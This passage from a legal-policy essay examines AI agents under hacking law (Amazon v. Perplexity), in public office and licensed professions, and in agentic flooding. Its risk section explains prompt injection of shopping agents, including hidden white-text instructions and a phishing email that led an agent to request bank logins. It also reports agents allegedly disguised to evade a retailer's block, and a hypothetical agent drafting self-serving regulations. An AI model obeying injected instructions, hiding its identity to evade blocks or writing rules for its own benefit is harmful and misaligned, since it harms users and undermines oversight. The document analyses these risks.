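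The appeals court did not rule on authorisation, because it decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. Judge Smith began with the data's route. When a user opens a product page, her browser requests it from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to her computer, where the Assistant reads it. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from her computer and send back instructions, but they never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Smith took the clearest account of this from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and several other organisations.

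He then turned to the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. That means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one using it to gain access. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or some part of it. Smith held that the user entered, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not entering.

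The rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused supported this, and it applies to the CFAA in civil suits too. Smith also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who had asked it to might be guilty of helping. He doubted that Congress meant to make people criminals for how they shopped online.

*Power Ventures* posed a problem for this reasoning, since Power had also acted through its members' accounts. Smith answered that the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorisation. That is a fair reading, but it means that two companies with similar excuses got opposite results partly because nobody had argued about access in 2016.

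The court's view of access is easy to defend in ordinary language, since a man who tells his friend over the telephone which drawer to open has not entered the house. But if the friend obeys without looking, most people would hold the man on the telephone responsible for what happens, and a user who asks for a kettle and goes off to make lunch is fairly close to the friend's position. The Californian statute made this problem harder to avoid, because it also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers decide which button the Assistant presses. In the thinnest part of the opinion, a single paragraph, Smith said that the question was still which person had caused the access, and that it was the user.

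Two other cases suggest that Amazon might have had trouble even if it had proved access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look in that database. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Comet's failure to identify itself only breached Amazon's conditions and that, under *Van Buren*, such a breach is a matter for contract law. This argument goes slightly too far, since the Supreme Court left open whether limits in a contract can count under the CFAA.

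The other case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought this was probably lawful under the CFAA, because nobody needs authorisation to read a page that is open to everyone. Amazon's customer accounts are behind passwords, so the holding doesn't cover them. Smith used *hiQ* for its more general point that Congress wrote the CFAA to stop people breaking into computers.

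### The shop's right to refuse

Amazon argues more broadly that a business may decide which software it deals with. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), compares shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision about whether to take part. Perplexity denies that it is such a middleman. In court it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while the Assistant navigates them on its own.

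Perplexity also argues that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Amazon has its own AI shopping products, but a shop can be entitled to make a rule even if its reason is selfish.

Perplexity confuses two things when it tells users that the Assistant has their permissions and their rights. A user's power to buy a kettle is her own, and she can exercise it through anyone she likes. But Amazon grants her permission to use its website, on its own conditions, and she cannot extend that permission to others. Similarly, a gym member can send a friend to pay her subscription but not to swim in her place. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't fully solve the problem, because Amazon can restrict which tools its users bring, just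 as a gym can ban its members from using flippers. On the this-user reading, then, the agent gets only as much access as Amazon's terms give the user, and a shop that doesn't want agents can write terms that keep them out.

How strongly the law should enforce such terms is a separate question. A gym can expel a member for breaking its dress code, but it can't have her prosecuted for burglary. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees risks on both sides. Website owners need a right to refuse access so they can fend off attacks, but they will claim more than they need. If every site's conditions legally barred entry, people could incur serious liability by failing to check whether they were allowed to visit. The Ninth Circuit's compromise, which stops Amazon from using the hacking statute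 but lets it set terms for its customers, seems about right for one shopper buying a kettle.

### Whether the agent must say what it is

Every browser sends websites a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software. Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon wanted Comet to use this line to show when the Assistant was active. Kaba argues that without such a signal a shop can't monitor agents, restrict those that behave badly or even start a conversation with the companies that make them. Perplexity says an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". It also had a practical reason to object, because Amazon could use the signal to block the Assistant. Having to identify the agent would then in effect mean having to ask Amazon's permission.

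Agency law offers limited guidance here. It has many rules about agents who conceal whom they act for, but Amazon knew whose account was being used and whose card would pay. It didn't know that software was doing the clicking. The council officer who receives a planning objection doesn't need to know whether software sent it. Amazon has more reason to care, because it designs its pages to influence human shoppers and has to work out whether an odd sequence of clicks comes from a customer, a customer's agent or a thief.

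Amazon has the better case on honesty, at least if Kaba's account of the August update is right. Comet is built on Chrome's open-source code, and such browsers often send Chrome's user-agent string so that websites display properly, which need not be deceptive. Changing the software to get past a block aimed at it is harder to excuse. But Perplexity has good reason to fear exclusion. A legislature could address both concerns by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting the reasons for which a very large shop may turn them away, but a court applying a hacking statute cannot set those rules.

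### Risks that a human shopper doesn't bring

Finally, Amazon argued that agents endanger its customers. The main danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or a message and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Kaba cites a report that one click on a malicious link could make Comet's agent steal data. Kaba also cites security audits in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked its user for her bank login. According to the letter, Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

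Perplexity says it stores users' credentials locally, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). It also told the court that it had dealt with the reported weaknesses and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. Smith found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

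People fall for phishing emails too, but an agent reading a page about kettles can also be hijacked by instructions hidden in white text, which a person would not obey. So Amazon was right that agents bring a new kind of risk, though it proved little about the size of that risk in its own shop. The ordinary-person limit would not stop a hijacked agent from buying a gift card for a stranger with the user's money, because the limit depends only on what the user may lawfully do, and she may lawfully buy the card herself.

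Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. Smith gave this complaint little weight, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant and might well blame it rather than Amazon for a poor choice.

### What Amazon can still try

Smith limited the ruling to access under the hacking statutes and to the facts before the court. The outcome may therefore depend on where an agent runs. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre and logged in to Amazon from there, its computers would communicate directly with Amazon's. The court's main reason for clearing Perplexity would then no longer apply, even though the user's request, her account and the kettle would be the same. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers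 to build agents that work through users' own devices.

Smith left open the possibility that a provider might control its agent so closely, even on a user's device, that a court would treat the provider as the one entering the website. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats for Hannah Montana concerts. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG helped disguise where their requests came from. Goldman wonders whether, under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether RMG's defeat means that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other legal theory. Nobody yet knows how much help a provider can give before a court would treat it as the one entering.

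The most obvious other legal theory is contract. According to the opinion, Amazon can still control access through its terms of service for users, but those terms bind only the people who accept them. IAPP points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to customers who use or allow one, and Perplexity is not a customer in that sense. Amazon could close a customer's account or sue her, but few retailers want to sue their customers. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself, perhaps through the accounts it ran in 2024, or had wrongfully induced customers to break them.

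Amazon has already moved in this direction. On 21 September 2026 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and Constantin reports that it now relies on contract law. It had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon can block any agent it detects without a court's permission, so for now the outcome may depend more on whether it can detect agents than on the law.

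The ruling also leaves open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs. One of these is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, here Amazon's servers. In California, the owner generally has to show that the intruder damaged the computers or impaired how they work. One agent shopping for a kettle would be very unlikely to do that, but a few million agents checking the price every minute might. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss traffic on that scale.

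## Public offices and licensed professions

An ordinary user cannot authorize an agent to fine a customer, award a contract to build a road or prescribe an antibiotic, because the user has none of these powers to pass on. A shop can't grant them by rewriting its terms, as Amazon could to admit shopping agents. The ordinary-person limit withholds these powers more clearly than any others. Some governments have nevertheless begun to give them to software, or have announced that they will, on the view that a good enough agent may hold more power than a private person does.

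### How the law reserves official power

However able a person is, they need a proper appointment to hold official power. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the US Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for an investment adviser because staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than the commissioners, had appointed the judge in his case. The adviser didn't have to show that the judge had made a mistake in deciding it.

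American federal law also limits which work the government may hire outsiders to do. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgements in making government decisions. It excludes gathering information and giving advice. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office gives examples, including commanding troops, deciding cases, awarding contracts and hiring federal staff. It also warns agencies about contractors whose work is so nearly finished that the official has nothing left to decide.

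Congress wrote the definition with contractors in mind, and it fits software awkwardly. When an agency runs a model on its own computers, its lawyers can argue that federal employees are doing the work with a tool. But if no official looks at the individual case, it is hard to see how any employee has performed the function.

Government officials delegate constantly. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may take decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could take them all himself. The court added that a minister who gave an important decision to someone too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament. American courts presume that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates but not to outsiders.

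Overworked ministers have reason to delegate decisions to software, and several legislatures have passed statutes to allow it. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Since 2017 German authorities have been able to issue fully automatic decisions where a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. In the United States, a supervisor must personally approve most tax penalties in writing, but the tax code exempts those "automatically calculated through electronic means", so they get less human review. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied that exception to a penalty that a program had worked out with no human involved.

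A citizen can lose out when no statute covers a computer's output. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum would clear his tax debt, including interest. He paid it, and the office then asked for the interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The tax office therefore didn't have to honor the letter, unlike Air Canada, which had to pay for its chatbot's statements to a passenger.

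### Advising, drafting and deciding

The same model may be used to tell a judge what a word usually means, to draft her opinion or to rule in her place, and may produce much the same text each time. Only ruling requires a public power. Anyone may write a draft judgment and send it to the court, but it has no legal effect until a judge adopts it. The ordinary-person limit therefore allows an agent to advise and to draft.

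Judges and legislative staff already use AI in their work. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention a Colombian judge who used it to help with a ruling in 2023. A year later, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom began asking it for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. They also cite a survey in which a fifth of staff in American state legislatures said they used it.

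The best-known AI-written law comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 a councillor asked ChatGPT for a bill about charges for stolen water meters, and his colleagues passed it before he told them ChatGPT had written it. The council both held and exercised the power to make that law, since its members could read the bill and vote it down. But drafting can influence a law in ways the vote doesn't reveal. A legislator who asks for a bill about water meters may also receive a deadline and an exception she didn't ask for, and a busy council may enact them.

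National governments have larger plans for AI. Kolt notes that the United Arab Emirates has said it will use AI to draft laws nationally, and cites a January 2026 report that the US Department of Transportation planned to use it to write regulations. Neither plan would transfer the legal power to make rules to AI. A US department must still publish most proposed rules, consider the public's comments and defend its reasons in court, which would be difficult if its secretary hadn't read the draft.

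Two Florida cases about red-light cameras suggest how courts can distinguish making a decision from merely approving one. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a private company chose which photographs to send to the police, an officer clicked "accept", and the company's computers then issued the ticket. An appeals court held that the city had unlawfully given away its power to issue tickets. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court let the city of Aventura use a contractor to sort photographs under written guidelines, because a police officer still decided whether each driver had broken the law.

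An official with a high approval rate may still be deciding each case. For example, an officer who accepts 98 of 100 clear photographs may be doing the job well. A better test is whether he has the time and evidence to disagree, and whether he ever does.

### Albania's virtual minister

The most famous case of AI in public office is also the least substantial. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a computer-generated woman in folk costume, as a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website.

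Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, but did not appoint it, and the Albanian Government's list of the cabinet mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. Humans therefore formally hold all the power, and they seem to exercise all of it too. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) cites an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who sees no public evidence that the system has come to make decisions on its own.

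Rama has since described a more modest role for AI. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government press page, he said AI would help write technical specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids in a new centralised procurement system, while people would still make the decisions. Work on building the system was about to begin.

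Even that role could matter a great deal, because whoever writes a specification can decide who wins. If a tender for buses requires an unusual door width, only one manufacturer may be able to bid. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. The investigation continues, and the tenders in question do not include Diella's development. But if a government replaces a tender officer with software, a company can bribe the people who run the software.

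### Licences to prescribe and to practise law

Licensed professionals have less power over other people than officials do, since a patient can ignore a prescription but a driver can't ignore a fine. States also license anyone who meets the standard, so the argument about an AI prescriber is mostly about whether it is competent and who pays if it isn't. Under US federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it, and the states decide whom to license.

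Utah has lifted some of its restrictions for Doctronic, a company whose AI system has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls this a "significant departure from traditional state medical practice controls". The system may only renew what a licensed clinician has already prescribed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient picks from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system issues a renewal, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician.

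Few prescriptions, if any, can have reached that last stage. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The reviews stop for a group of medicines only after 1,250 requests, so at most one group could have reached that point, and none could have if only completed renewals count. Utah has given the AI the power to renew prescriptions by itself, but doctors have probably checked most of its work.

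Doctronic says that its system agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. Those are the company's own figures, and they come from a small sample. Even if nobody came to harm in 600 renewals, the true rate of harm could statistically be as high as about one in 200.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relaxes specified rules for twelve months, makes the company fully responsible for running the system and leaves injured patients free to sue it. Either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. But Utah cannot waive federal law, and the pilot depends partly on the federal Food and Drug Administration, which has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

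In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter of concern signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot halted. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record, which a family doctor would normally have. By October the state had added pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic's twelve months end in January 2027.

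The rules on practising law raise a different difficulty, because they let people act for themselves. A tenant may write her own defence to an eviction claim and argue it in court, but in most American states a neighbour who isn't a lawyer may not do it for her. Whether her AI agent may write the defence depends on whether the agent is more like a tool she uses or another person acting for her. A federal court in Texas took the second view in 1999 when it banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. The state legislature promptly changed the law to permit such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

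Texas was right to change the law, since the tenant is using a power of her own. She still needs protection from sellers who exaggerate. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. English regulators took a different approach in May 2025, when they authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Software does much of the firm's work, and named solicitors are accountable for it.

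### The argument for machine judges

Supporters of more powerful agents can point out that people do some of these jobs badly. Courts have long queues, and two judges may give very different sentences for the same offence. An agent could apply one standard to everyone, at any hour and for very little money. Nonalgorithmic, though sceptical of Utah's pilot, accepts that a one-minute renewal matters to a patient with no car or nearby doctor.

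The legal scholar Eugene Volokh goes furthest. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), which Kolt quotes, he argues that if software regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions, "we should in principle accept it as a judge", provided it is secure against hacking. He would assess both software and human judges by the quality of what they write, since nobody can see inside a human judge's head either.

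In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges did the opposite. People who value consistency will prefer the model, but those who think mercy belongs in the law may prefer the judges. Even the model's consistency is uncertain, because Jonathan Choi found that off-the-shelf models interpreted legal texts differently when the prompt was reworded.

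Newer models may well do better, but Volokh's test would still leave out valid appointment, which the judge in *Lucia* lacked. A barrister who wins every such competition cannot sentence anyone without being appointed a judge. Appointment gives the public a known person whom somebody chose and can discipline or remove. Persuasiveness is also a risky test because an opinion that misstates the evidence can persuade readers who haven't seen that evidence.

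### Errors, discretion and perfect enforcement

Frank Pasquale makes the opposing case in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), arguing that legal work is more than applying fixed rules to facts, and that people need explanations from someone accountable for them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme lends this argument some support. The government used software to look for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year, although many claimants had worked for only part of it. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Humans chose this method, so the software did not cause the mistake. But the scheme had removed most of the officials who looked at individual files, and an official who saw the file of a student with a summer job would probably have noticed the error.

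An error in widely used software also reaches further than one official's error. Kolt expects agents that write and interpret law to run on a handful of models, so one model's bias could appear in many courts and ministries at once. Schneier and Sanders worry for this reason about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary, though they do not object to independent judges choosing their own AI tools. An agent might also have a stake in the rules it writes. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations because they would make its own transactions easier.

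Kolt's most original worry is "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the smallest offence. Police forces now catch only a fraction of offenders, and legislatures set penalties with that in mind. If one speeding offence in a hundred leads to a £100 fine, each offence costs the driver £1 on average. Perfect enforcement would raise that to £100, so a commuter who drifts over the limit twice a day would owe £200 a day under the same law. Training the agents to obey the law wouldn't help, because the fines would be lawful.

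A legislature could respond by cutting the fine to £1, which would deal with speeding well enough but do less for Kolt's other concerns. Civil disobedience depends on people being able to break an unjust law for long enough to make their point. Someone who wants to challenge a law in court might be punished before the challenge makes any progress. And whoever controls the agents would have an enforcement power that no police chief has ever had, because a police chief needs thousands of officers to cooperate.

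### When the principal is an official

A judge doesn't own the power to sentence people. She can't sell it or lend it to someone else while she is away, and she shouldn't be able to give it to an AI agent just because she is the agent's principal. The this-user reading would allow her to do so, but any such transfer should require a decision by the legislature.

The limit needs an exception for access to information. Ordinary people are not allowed to read strangers' tax returns, so a strict version would stop a tax inspector's agent from summarising a return she is reviewing. The agent can have that access without any power to decide what the taxpayer owes.

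The principle could reasonably be relaxed further for decisions that require no judgement and give applicants what they asked for. If a resident has the right address and no unpaid fines, an official who renews her parking permit by hand adds only delay. Germany's rule on automatic decisions is a good model, as long as a person reconsiders any refusal. Renewing a blood-pressure prescription at the same dose may turn out to be similar, though Utah will need many more renewals to find out. Fines and sentences are different, because the people who receive them never asked for a decision and sometimes need an exception that the rules don't provide for. A man who ran a red light while driving his wife to hospital should be able to reach somebody with the power to cancel the ticket.

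## How speed and numbers change a lawful act

A resident may write to the council about a new block of flats as often as she likes. Legislators had no need to set a maximum, because each letter takes her an evening. A rule limiting AI agents to the powers of an ordinary citizen gives the same permission to software that can write a letter in seconds.

Suppose 500 residents object to the flats on the car park, and the planning office can read 40 letters a day. If each resident's agent sends one letter, the office finishes in 12.5 working days. If each agent sends 20, with separate letters about daylight, traffic, drains and so on, the office receives 10,000 letters and needs 250 working days, about a year. An English council normally has 13 weeks to decide a large application, enough time for this office to read 2,600 letters. Each letter is lawful, but together they stop the council from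 doing its job. This is aggregation, in which acts that are harmless alone combine to do harm.

### When effort no longer limits people

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, expect people to make a request of government when its likely benefit exceeds its cost. Individuals are seldom so calculating, but large groups often behave roughly this way. If p is the chance that a letter changes the outcome, B is what that outcome is worth to the resident and c is the cost of writing, she writes when pB > c. If keeping her daylight is worth £2,000 to her and one more letter improves her chances by one in 200, the letter is worth £10. That is too little to justify an evening's work, but more than enough if an agent can write the letter for ten pence. As c approaches zero, almost any letter that might help becomes worth sending.

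Besides the work of writing, Schmitz and colleagues count the effort of learning the rules and the strain of dealing with officials as part of the burden, and agents can reduce both. Even modest reductions can matter. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

Governments design their services around an expected level of use, according to TNO's *When AI floods government services*. Delays rise sharply as use approaches capacity. In the simplest textbook model, letters arrive at random at an average of λ a day, the office can read μ a day, and a letter takes 1/(μ − λ) days on average to get through. If the office can read 40 letters a day, the average is a tenth of a day when 30 arrive daily, one day when 39 arrive, and ten days when 39.9 arrive. Above 40, the backlog keeps growing. The delay also affects people who did nothing to cause it, such as a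 wheelchair user who wrote once about the pavement.

The officer could save time by grouping letters that make the same argument, since planning decisions depend on reasons rather than the number of objectors. But agents can word every letter differently, so she has to read each one to find out whether it repeats an argument.

The letters may also be less independent than they look. Kolt's worry about one model's bias spreading through many courts applies to residents' agents too. Suppose each letter has a 2% chance of misstating the council's policy on building heights. If 500 people err independently, about ten letters will be wrong, and the officer will see the correct reading in the other 490. If all 500 use the same model and it errs the same way for everyone, there is a 98% chance that no letter is wrong and a 2% chance that they all are. The average number of errors is ten either way,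 but when all 500 letters contain the same mistake, the officer may take their agreement for confirmation.

Speed causes a different problem when programs react to one another. *Speed* (Chesterman, 2021) gives share trading as an example of a lawful activity that computers have changed just by doing it faster. On 6 May 2010 an American fund began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. According to the regulators' report, high-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures kept falling until the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling futures is legal for anyone with the money and a broker, but a person watching a screen could not have worked out what was happening in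 time to stop it.

### What any member of the public could see

American courts have applied a test much like the ordinary-person limit to the police. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the police often need a warrant to search. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers without a warrant flew a plane over a man's fenced garden at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because any member of the public flying over could have seen the same plants.

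*Florida v. Riley* (1989) extended the idea to a helicopter 400 feet above a greenhouse. Four justices asked whether a member of the public could lawfully have flown there. Justice O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, asked instead whether people flew there often enough that the owner should have expected it. The ordinary-person limit uses the first test. O'Connor's test would restrict agents much more, because hardly any resident sends 20 letters about one building.

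In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house from a car to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Anyone may park on a public street and look at a house, but the Court held that using the camera was a search. The camera revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going in, and it was not in general public use. That second reason weakens as a device gets cheaper and more people use it, and it would give little protection against AI agents, which anyone can download.

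The test failed for long-term tracking. In 1983 the Court had let the police use a radio beeper to help them follow a car, because anyone may watch a car on a public road. *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a man whose Jeep the police had tracked by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority's reason was that the police had physically attached a device to the Jeep, but five justices thought that tracking someone for so long could itself invade privacy. The appeals court had reasoned that a stranger might see any one of the trips but almost certainly would not see them all. A month of trips also reveals things that no single trip does, such as weekly clinic visits that suggest a course of treatment.

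In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court went further and held that police generally needed a warrant to obtain a suspect's location records from his phone company. The police had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days. By then a majority had accepted that many observations, each of which anyone could have made, may together require permission.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect with a team of five cars costs $275 an hour, while tracking him by GPS for 28 days costs about 36 cents an hour. For a month like the one in *Jones*, that is about $185,000 against $240. They suggested that a new technique probably violates people's expectations of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. This rule is crude, but it measures the cost of following someone, which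 changed while following a car on a public road remained lawful.

The reasoning in *Jones* and *Carpenter* also applies to private agents. A resident's agent could collect every planning objection, court record and charity run listing that mentions her neighbour and work out when his house is empty. But the legal rule wouldn't stop her, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only government. A private person can't apply for a warrant, and Americans have a constitutional right to gather and publish a great deal of information about each other.

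In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a freedom-of-information case, journalists asked the FBI for its summary of a man's criminal record. Any convictions would have been public in some courthouse, but the Supreme Court let the FBI refuse because a single file would destroy the "practical obscurity" of scattered paper records. Chesterman gives the example of divorce papers, which acquaintances were unlikely to find while the only copy sat in a government office. The Court could protect the man because the FBI held the only convenient compilation, but an AI agent that can search every court's website can make its own.

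Some laws on private conduct already prohibit repeating an act that is lawful when done once. In England, harassment requires a course of conduct, so fifty messages to a former girlfriend may be a crime although one is not. An agent under the ordinary-person limit would be bound by such rules as well as having an ordinary person's permissions. But legislators wrote these rules for the few areas where people had the stamina to do harm by repetition.

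### Courts, consultations and code

The best measurements of AI's effect on volume come from American federal courts, where people may sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented cases, excluding prisoners' cases, made up about 11% of civil cases for two decades and then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), self-represented people filed 41,490 new suits in 2025, up from about 23,000 a year before 2023. By the second quarter of 2025, entries such as motions and orders in the first 180 days of these cases were 158% above their earlier average. An AI detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

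Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, points out that consumer debt and defaults have also increased, and that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. But the recent rise is several times larger, and its pattern fits AI better than economic hardship. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports only small increases where legal help is cheap or easy to find, and none in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form. Debt should have increased small-claims filings too, whereas a program that drafts legal prose is of little use for a one-page form.

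Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases of "agentic flooding" of government services in 11 jurisdictions. In nearly all of them, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. The collection can't show how common flooding is, because a case qualified only if officials or another credible source had blamed AI. But submissions were longer and more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, which suggests that length and complexity are a bigger problem than numbers. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some letters to these courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

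British public bodies report the same pattern. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Guardian* story, reports that, according to an association of local-government lawyers, most complaints are now ten times as long as before. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in a year, though only 5% more than the previous peak. In the planning example, 500 letters ten times the usual length would take 125 working days to read, even if each agent sent only one.

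In 2023, before the current agents existed, the British government asked for views on smoking and youth vaping. It classed 77% of almost 120,000 responses as fraudulently generated by bots and excluded them from its analysis, according to Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. Nearly all of these responses opposed restrictions on vapes. No citizen may answer a consultation as several thousand invented people, so this case is a poor example of lawful acts adding up. The ordinary-person limit would forbid such responses, but someone willing to invent respondents is unlikely to choose an agent that observes the limit.

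Open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone may use, is a case where most of the senders are real. An outsider who wants to change a program sends its maintainers a "pull request" containing the new code, which a maintainer has to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI saves contributors time partly by shifting the work of checking to these reviewers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 projects and found that they received more requests in 2025 but accepted a smaller share. Among people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% lower than expected from earlier trends.

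*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as "slop", meaning worthless generated work. It found 62 from January 2026 and 335 from July. Those numbers are small for so many projects, and two projects accounted for over 40% of the total, though many maintainers presumably close bad requests without labelling them. Most AI-assisted code is not slop. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code and found that developers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of requests written by people.

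Good submissions can overwhelm people too. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, and for years the project paid people for reporting security flaws. In mid-2025 about two reports arrived each week. Roughly a fifth were AI slop and only 5% described real flaws, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. He ended the rewards at the start of February 2026. The slop largely disappeared, but the number of reports doubled. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a later post on the blog, says 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as real flaws.

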